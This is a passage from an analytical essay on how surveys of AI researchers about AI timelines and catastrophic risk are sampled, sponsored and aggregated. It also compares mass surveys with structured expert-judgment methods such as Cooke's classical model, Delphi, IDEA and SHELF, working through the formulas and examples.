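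According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which makes the gap look larger. That cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well, which is still low for an idea central to many arguments about extinction.

Respondents who were least concerned about catastrophic risk also knew the least about these ideas. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. Learning the arguments may well make researchers more worried, but those who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. They were both highly concerned and highly familiar with the ideas, which would produce some of the pattern even if concern and familiarity were unrelated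 among everyone else.

The test also measures vocabulary. A researcher who has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" may still understand that a robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off. Some respondents were also unfamiliar with ideas outside safety. 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, or knew it only by name, although the figure for academics was 26%. So Field's results are good evidence that many AI researchers have not read the safety literature, but weaker evidence that they would change their minds if they did.

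The mix of specialists in a survey matters because different groups hold very different opinions. Field's respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers averaged 1.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. With the same group averages, a sample split equally between academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, clearly on the side of disagreement.

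Experience within AI research seems to matter less, at least for predicting dates. ESPAI's respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, and many of the most cited researchers did not answer. That would be a serious problem if senior researchers had very different expectations, but Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on forecasts of HLMI. Senior researchers' extra knowledge may not be the kind that helps with such a forecast.

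Where people work may matter more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Researchers at leading AI companies took the possibility of explosive growth, in which AI rapidly improves itself, more seriously than academics did. The company researchers may know something academics don't, since they can use systems before release. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems best at coding and research to themselves, which would leave outsiders less informed.

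But company researchers may also have taken their jobs because they already expected AI to transform the world, and many would profit if it did. The interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The 20 of 25 participants who saw automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks therefore came from a group with an unusual interest in the subject. ESPAI has the opposite problem, since its organizers invite authors regardless of interest but get answers from relatively few people in industry.

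Estimating extinction risk requires knowledge from more than one profession, so it would make more sense to ask each group about the part it understands than to treat having published in AI as a qualification to answer every part.

### Sponsors and organisers

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on AI safety, paid for ESPAI 2023. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please any one funder, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on this and then introduce bias on purpose.

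This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but a sponsor can also influence a survey unintentionally. A foundation worried about AI will tend to support researchers who share the worry, and those researchers will ask about the things that worry them. ESPAI's organisers limited this influence by registering the survey and their analysis in advance and keeping most of the wording from earlier rounds. They also published anonymised answers, so critics who distrust the analysis can repeat it.

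Organisers can have a stake in a survey's results even without a sponsor. Field belonged to the fellowship that supplied most of the survey's safety researchers, and writes that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". This is a reason to check conclusions such as the 21% figure against the tables, but not to dismiss the survey, which includes sceptical statements as well as worried ones.

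The Future of Life Institute, which supported the IST survey, has organised an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Under IST's policy, the four authors are solely responsible for their analysis. Two of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the extinction estimates were below 1%, so they don't appear to have been skewed to support the Future of Life Institute's campaigns.

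The publicity is harder to defend. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), begins with the claim that most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the figure as 61%, but this counts only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so their risk estimates could have been slightly below the level they would tolerate. If the other 55 respondents had all given definite answers, the share could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%. Many of them were unable to give one, since about a quarter of those asked for an acceptable level of risk said they were too uncertain to name it.

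The Institute for Security and Technology also writes in its press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, however, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. A quarter of them gave 75% or more, so the share who thought it more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, and could happen to be 33%.

In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general write that the number of experts was meant to keep the sample from leaning too far in either direction. A larger sample can't do that, because a thousand people recruited through the same contacts would lean the same way as a hundred. Careful survey design also doesn't control which results reach the public after publication. The IST report contains 58 findings, and whoever writes the press release decides which ones most people will hear about.

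## How answers are combined into one figure

The answers that researchers gave in October 2023 have produced very different forecasts, depending on how they were combined. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the same answers put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%. He merged two questions, used a median instead of a mean, and fitted each respondent's curve slightly differently.

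| Analysis | Questions | How the curves are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | HLMI (every task) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published method | FAOL (every occupation) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method | Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues published 2116 for FAOL, not 2110. The difference may come from the code. Adamczewski rewrote it from scratch because the original required running notebooks by hand in an undocumented order.

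### Fitting a curve to three points

Respondents supply three pairs of a year and a probability, from which the analysts draw a whole curve. They could report the raw answers instead, but half of the respondents chose years and half chose probabilities, and only complete curves allow the two halves to be pooled. The published analysis uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years is

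$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx.$$

The number $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Two adjustable numbers can fit the curve to two points, but it passes through a third only by coincidence. If a respondent gives 5, 20 and 60 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, a gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, not 60.

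The software therefore squares the three differences in probability, adds them up, and picks the curve with the smallest total. This treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere. But going from 50% to 55% is a small change, while going from 94% to 99% raises the odds from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve can't match all three points, it often passes through two of them and misses the 10% or the 90% point badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies her odds by 777. He judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

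His remedy is a family of "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. He developed them, and they are available through a paid service, so he has some interest in their being useful. But he reports that they make hardly any difference to the combined forecast, and that a better measure of the misses doesn't either. He does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

Errors in individual curves have little effect on the mean, partly because it averages so many of them. Raising one person's probability from 90% to 99.98% adds ten points to one of 1,714 curves, which moves their mean by 0.006 points. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the mean would be only 1.5 points too high. Most of the fits are acceptable, and the bad ones are wrong near the ends of the curve, so they have especially little effect on the year with a 50% chance.

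### Mean or median, merged or apart

Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts can combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people think the event will never happen and the analysts code "never" as 100 million years. In the fixed-probabilities form, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Three answers of "never" among about 380 would be enough to produce that mean.

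The median gives the same result whether it is taken over the probabilities for a given year or over the years for a given probability. Each respondent's cumulative probability curve never falls, so if half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance by 2073, half of them also reach 50% by 2073. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) had shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that it holds under certain conditions. This convenience is Adamczewski's only reason for preferring the median to the mean of probabilities, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

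The mean and the median differ most at low and high probabilities. For the mean to reach 80%, the doubters' estimates have to rise too, and some of their estimates for full automation of labor (FAOL) stay near zero for centuries, which is why the table includes a date as late as 2843. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents do. It therefore reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities sooner, which makes the forecast look more certain.

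Neither the mean nor the median is a good summary when opinion is polarised, as Adamczewski found it to be on FAOL for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of answers near zero and another near 100%. The mean can be a value that nobody believes, and the median can swing enormously when opinion is closely divided. Suppose four of ten people say 95% and six say 5%. The mean is 41% and the median is 5%. If two of the six switch to 95%, the mean rises to 59% and the median jumps to 95%.

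Nearly all of the shift in the year for a 50% chance, from 2047 to Adamczewski's 2073, comes from including the answers about occupations. Taking the median mostly narrows the range around that year. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps tasks and occupations apart, his method and the published one give very similar years for a 50% chance. A rough interpolation between the years in the table also suggests that a simple average of the two published curves would reach 50% in about 2070, close to his result.

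Adamczewski has moderate confidence in merging the answers to the two questions, one about tasks and the other about occupations. Merging them makes sense if the questions are different wordings of one question. If respondents took them to mean different things, the combined date of 2073 doesn't estimate when either event will happen. He also chose to give the two questions equal weight. More people answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations until they counted as much. Without that step, the combined date would have been earlier.

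### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

Research on forecasting offers a third rule, which often gives lower figures for unlikely events. If $n$ people give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the arithmetic mean is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

If $n$ is even, the median is halfway between the two middle answers. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first turns each probability into odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$, then multiplies them, takes the $n$th root and turns the result back into a probability:

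$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. For five experts who give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 15.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, is 6.6%.

Adamczewski uses a pair of forecasts to show what the arithmetic mean leaves out. One person says 1% and another says 10%, so the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The geometric rule takes the square root of the product of their odds, 1/99 and 1/9, which gives odds of about 0.0335, or a probability of 3.2%. If the first person drops from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold change that ought to reflect strong evidence, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%.

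That is an advantage if the first person knows something the second doesn't, because the combined figure should respond to that knowledge. If she is overconfident, the geometric rule lets her overconfidence dominate the result. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, argues for the arithmetic mean using the same pair of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the two people has the correct probability and the reader has no idea which. The chance of the event is then half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%.

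With ESPAI's answers, the geometric rule fails before this question arises. The rule multiplies odds, and a probability of 0% means odds of zero, so a single answer of 0% is enough to make the combined figure 0%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined figure 100%. If both appear, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on pooling AI forecasts, uses 50% in such cases. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that this is a convention and doesn't follow from the rule.

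Such answers are common in the survey. In the fixed-years form, the median chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the group gave zero. The fitted curves add more, because a computer can store a probability as small as a billionth of a billionth but rounds one equally close to 100% to exactly 100%. This rounding treats extreme optimists as certain, but not equally extreme pessimists.

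An analyst can avoid zeros by setting a floor and a ceiling, for example by treating every answer below 1% as 1%. But the result depends on the floor. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, a floor of 1% gives 3.2% and a floor of 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski considers the choice too subjective for a headline figure. He found that the published arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric rule with a floor of about 10% and a ceiling of about 90%. In effect, the published method treats a researcher who says 1% much like one who says 10%. This is odd because the survey asks half of its respondents for the years in which they would give 10% and 90%.

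### Which rule has scored best

Nobody can score the rules on human-level AI yet, but researchers have compared them on large sets of questions with known answers. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, used 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people post and update probabilities for future events. The table shows one of his two measures, the Brier score. It is the average of $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

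| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The arithmetic mean, which ESPAI uses, came last in both columns, though not by much. A constant forecast of 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230, so every rule achieved most of the available improvement over that baseline. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic mean's score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric rule did. Weighting by recency can't help within an ESPAI round, because all the answers are equally old.

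The last row of the table uses "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power $d$ greater than 1. With $d = 1.5$, a pooled forecast of 20% becomes 11% and one of 80% becomes 89%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). It beat several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

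Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains why extremizing can help. In his example, two experts start at 50%, and each sees evidence that moves her to two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at two thirds. If their evidence was independent, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so the combined forecast should be 80%, but averaging would still give two thirds. The less their information overlaps, the more extremizing is appropriate. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a more mechanical reason. Someone whose real estimate is near 0% has far more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

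These results support extremizing an AI survey less strongly than they seem to. Sevilla chose the powers behind the last row, 1.5 and 1.55, because they worked well on the same questions, which may make the method look better than it is. He also tried a power that Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, about 1.73 for large groups, and it scored just as well without tuning. But Neyman told Sevilla that the power should ultimately come from data, and no such data exist for AI researchers' long-range forecasts. Researchers who read the same papers and follow the same product launches also share much of their information, and in that case Neyman's argument calls for little or no extremizing.

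Extremizing would not change the most quoted date, the one given a 50% chance, because 50% means odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. But with $d = 1.5$ it could cut a pooled extinction estimate from 5% to 1.2%. That calculation pushes the forecast away from 50%, as if everyone had started from even odds. Sevilla got his best scores by pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", although he knew that share only in hindsight. If researchers' common starting point for extinction were 1%, the same procedure would raise 5% to almost 11%. There is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to choose the starting point, so extremizing this estimate requires assuming one, and the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

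### A narrow band around a wide spread

The analysts calculate the thin band around the published average curve, a 95% confidence interval, by repeatedly resampling the respondents and checking how much the average changes. In the fixed-years form, 837 people gave a mean chance of 34.7% for HLMI within 20 years. Even if every answer had been either 0% or 100%, the widest spread possible, the interval would extend only about three points either side of the mean. The middle 70% of the actual answers ran from 4% to 75%.

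Adamczewski thinks the interval is secondary and replaces it with a shaded area that contains the middle half of the individual curves. The area runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He would have liked to show more of the respondents, but an area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart. Showing the spread is the change he is most confident about.

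Readers can learn little about disagreement from the slope of the average curve. If ten researchers are each certain that a milestone will arrive in a different decade of the century, their average curve climbs slowly over the century. The curve is almost the same if all ten think every decade is equally likely. A reader who sees only the combined curve can't tell whether the researchers disagree completely, as in the first case, or agree completely, as in the second.

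### Why thousands of respondents can count as three

The narrow interval also leaves out errors that respondents share, which averaging doesn't remove. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources dependent in this way provide only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper limits "remarkably low".

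The formula takes only a few steps. Suppose every person's error has variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of its typical size, and any two people's errors have correlation $r$. With $r = 0$ one person's error says nothing about another's, and with $r = 1$ everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average of $n$ answers is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent people has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to whom the group is equivalent:

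$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For the 2,778 respondents of 2023 and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2,778 divided by 834.1, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people | Limit for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

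However large a survey is, its respondents are worth at most $1/r$ independent ones, where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten respondents provide most of the forecasting accuracy that the whole survey can, and the growth from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023 added practically nothing. Finding people who make different mistakes would help more. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent ones, slightly more than the 2,778 at 0.3. The large sample is still useful for measuring what researchers think and for comparing wordings.

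Shared error moves all the answers together, so it can't be detected from their spread. Suppose researchers' dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of 20 years. With 2,778 answers, the confidence interval for the average would be less than a year either way. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 13 years.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgments in other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts, the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In the paper's own model, such agreement comes mainly from the information experts use.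 Experts agree most when the available clues all point the same way, and also when they weight those clues similarly.

These figures should not go straight into the formula for an AI survey, because they measure how closely forecasts agree and the formula needs the correlation of the forecasters' errors. Two good forecasters agree partly because both are right. AI researchers also disagree widely, which suggests that much of their error is individual and that their correlation could be lower than in these fields. Even with a correlation of 0.1, though, 2,778 people would count as only about ten independent ones.

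The formula treats all respondents as equally accurate and the errors of every pair as equally correlated, although two colleagues at one company probably share more errors than a roboticist in Seoul and a statistician in Paris. It applies to a plain average of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to the year in which an average of curves reaches 50%. It also assumes that, before anyone looks at the question, errors are as likely to be too high as too low. A known tendency in one direction would add further error.

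The value of $r$ for AI surveys is unknown, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating it requires a set of questions that the same people have answered and whose outcomes are now known. Other fields have such records. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined Delft University of Technology's large database of expert panels and found correlations between experts in some of the studies. In those studies, methods that accounted for the correlations forecast better than methods that treated the experts as independent.

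## How structured expert judgment tests and weights a panel

ESPAI's averages count every respondent equally, including any who are bad at forecasting. In structured expert judgment, the organisers question a small panel under rules they fix in advance. In the best-known form, the experts also take a test, and their results determine how much weight each of them gets. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out this method in a 1991 book and called it the classical model because its scoring resembles the hypothesis tests of classical statistics.

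Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, review 45 panels that used the classical model, with 521 experts on subjects from nuclear accidents to falls from ladders. They distinguish three aims for a study. A census describes the views in a profession, which is what ESPAI does. Political consensus gives each interested party an equal say. "Rational consensus" requires the parties to agree on a method of producing one answer before they know the answer, and anyone who later rejects the answer has to explain what was wrong with the method. The classical model is meant for rational consensus.

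### Questions with known answers

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value. If asked how many papers a conference will accept next year, she might answer 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form is similar.

Some of the quantities are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The best seed questions ask for predictions in the experts' own field. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) suggests asking about vaccination rates in November when the official figures are due in December. Facts from the field that the experts have not seen are also acceptable, as are predictions from a neighbouring field. General-knowledge questions don't work. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999)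 gives the population of Wrocław as an example of what to avoid, because experts do no better than the public on such questions.

Even seed questions from the right field can test experts poorly. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random from year to year.

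A panel on AI could answer seed questions about the scores that new models will reach on a benchmark within six months. The method assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions of interest, but it is harder to know whether someone who predicts benchmark scores well also knows more about 2047. If nobody can find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise settling for one of the other aims. By that standard, a survey about machine consciousness can only be a census of expert views, because it has no relevant seed questions.

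### Scoring calibration

An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If her probabilities are right, the shares of true values that fall in them should be close to

$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The analyst counts how many of the $N$ true values fell in each range and divides by $N$ to get the actual shares $s_1, \dots, s_4$. The distance between the two sets of shares is

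$$D = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty range adds zero. $D$ is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move apart. Even a well-calibrated expert will rarely get exactly zero, because some true values will land in unlikely ranges by chance. If her probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, $D$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the fourth share is whatever remains). Her calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as hers:

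$$C = P(\chi^2_3 \ge D).$$

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, one true value falls below her range, four fall in each of the middle parts and one falls above. Her distance is

$$D = 20\,(0.1\ln 2 + 0.4\ln 0.889 + 0.4\ln 0.889 + 0.1\ln 2) \approx 0.89,$$

which gives a score of 0.83. No expert can do better with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer range.

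Expert C has counts of 4, 1, 2 and 3. Seven of the ten true values fell outside her ranges, when only about one should have. Her distance is 21.1 and her score is about 0.0001, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 10,000 tests. She is overconfident, because her ranges are far too narrow for what she knows.

### Scoring information

An expert could avoid C's mistake by giving enormous ranges, but her answers would then be useless. The second score therefore rewards precision. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that the expert's $k$th range takes up, her information score for the question is

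$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

The analyst averages this over the questions. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the interval scores zero, and her score rises as she concentrates it. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

The score depends on how an expert spreads her probability across the range as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75. Her range is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, but she also scores 1.15 because she has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. The true value has almost no effect on the score, so an expert can score highly and be completely wrong.

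### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 100%. Here are the three experts again, with made-up information scores and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
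|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 60% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 40% |
| C | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 2.8 | 0.0003 | 0% |

C has the highest information score, but even without a cut-off she would get only 0.02% of the weight. To match A, she would need an information score above 8,000. Calibration scores routinely differ by factors of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, one teacher had a calibration score of 0.18 and another had about four in a billion, while their information scores were 1.57 and 2.64.

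The analyst applies the weights to the experts' probability curves for the questions of interest. Suppose A gives a 10% chance that some quantity exceeds a dangerous level, B gives 20% and C gives 90%. The weighted average is 14%, whereas equal weights would give 40%.

The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn. For each one, the analyst combines the experts who remain and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. In this example, the options are to keep all three experts, only A and B, or only A. Often only one expert remains, as in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review.

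One of those panels forecast office rents for a Dutch property investor. The seed questions were about published rent indices for large cities. Of the five experts, a portfolio manager had the best calibration score, 0.33, and received all the weight. A risk analyst gave the most concentrated answers and had the worst calibration score, 0.00006.

Clients often ask how to justify giving an expert no weight. Cooke and Goossens recommend replying that "zero weight does not mean zero value", because other experts had already contributed the same knowledge. That reply fits a good expert who adds nothing new, but not C, who gets no weight because her ranges missed seven of the ten true values.

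### Why honest answers pay

Some scoring rules encourage experts to lie. Suppose an expert's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, honest answers will earn her 0.38 on average ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). She can raise this to 0.5 by claiming to be certain of the first outcome.

In the classical model, exaggerating confidence usually lowers an expert's weight. If A halved the width of all her ranges, her information score would roughly double. But if her uncertainty is bell-shaped, about four in ten true values would fall outside those ranges. Counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 give a calibration score of 0.10, about an eighth of her original score, so her weight before scaling would fall by about three quarters. Information scores have no upper limit, so without the cut-off an expert could in principle make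 up for very poor calibration with extremely narrow ranges.

Excessive caution also lowers her weight, but more slowly. If she gave ranges so wide that they caught every true value, with half on each side of her middle values, her calibration score would be 0.55 after ten questions. After 100 questions it would be 0.0001, as bad as C's. Cooke showed that an expert maximises her expected weight only by giving values that match her real beliefs, but because caution is penalised so slowly, his result applies only over a large number of questions. Critics say that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always makes honesty the best policy. Their criticism is fair for panels with only ten seed questions, which Cooke's result does not cover.

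The incentive also covers only the questions the analyst scores. An expert who wanted to alarm the public could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight and then exaggerate the risk she cares about. Analysts can mix the two kinds of question, but experts on an AI panel would still be able to tell a question about 2047 from one that will be settled in six months.

### How far to trust the scores

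Most experts fail the calibration test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on more recent studies, reports that only 140 of 530 experts passed. These were specialists answering questions about their own subjects, and there is little reason to assume that AI researchers would do better.

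The test is good at identifying experts like C but poor at ranking the others. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same ranges and the same counts as A and B. The second did worse only because four of her middle values were exactly right, and the model counts an exact hit as falling in the lower range. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between the two experts' scores, 0.83 and 0.39. But the weights depend directly on that difference, and equal information scores would give the first expert 68% of the weight and the second 32%. They also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that equal weighting avoids the uncertainty in assigning weights.

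Because of this fragility, analysts repeat the calculation with each seed question removed in turn. The Dutch rent study had 16 seed questions, and removing any one of eight of them changed the combined forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another. More seed questions would help. The original advice was to use eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and covers up to 35 questions of interest.

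But extra questions add little if their answers depend on the same thing. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts whose seed questions shared a common cause. A sound test would fail 5% of them at the 0.05 threshold. When the questions were strongly related, the classical score failed 14% of the experts with ten questions and 68% with 100. Calleo's correction treats related questions as a smaller number of independent ones, much as correlated experts count as fewer people. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions counted as only 11 to 13 independent ones.

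Correlated seed questions would be a serious problem for an AI panel. If progress suddenly sped up, most benchmark results would exceed expectations at once. Nearly everyone would look badly calibrated because of that one surprise, and most of the weight would go to whoever had expected fast progress, for what was in effect a single correct guess. Seed questions about unrelated matters, such as chip exports, hiring and court rulings, would reduce the problem but would also be less relevant to the date of human-level AI.

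### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

The classical model addresses the problem that some experts judge their own uncertainty much worse than others. Three other methods focus on what happens when experts learn from one another.

Delphi, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is meant to let a group share its knowledge without deferring to its most senior or loudest member. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the extreme ones, and the experts answer again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* describes the reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods.

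Delphi still puts some pressure on experts to agree, because people who see that they are far from the group may move towards it without having learned anything. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that used the classical model, criticises Delphi for "forcing agreement". That is too harsh, since nobody has to change their answer, but agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. Cooke and Goossens also object that early Delphi studies asked only for single best guesses, which don't show how unsure each expert is.

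The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", keeps the rounds of estimates and adds a discussion between them. As Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, each expert first researches the questions and answers them privately. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them with a facilitator, and each expert answers privately again. The analyst combines these second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts do not have to agree.

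The question format is designed to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. An expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess, and then says how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two. Starting with the extremes makes her consider a range of outcomes before she settles on a best guess. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it.

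An IDEA discussion could help with the 69-year gap between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL. In a group of ten, someone would probably ask whether FAOL includes the time employers need to adopt the technology, and everyone could then answer the same question.

The Sheffield framework, usually called SHELF, asks the group for one probability distribution. The experts first write down their own judgments, then compare and debate them. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the group agrees on a distribution that fits. This lets the group consider why its members disagree, which no averaging formula can do. If two experts rely on the same flawed paper, the group can notice this and discount both judgments, whereas an average would count the error twice. However, the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a confident speaker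 can still sway the group.

### A small panel compared with a mass survey

ESPAI collected answers from 2,778 people in 2023. For the classical model, Cooke and Goossens recommend about eight experts on a subject and require at least four. If AI researchers share many of their errors, the smaller panel loses less accuracy than one would expect from the difference in size.

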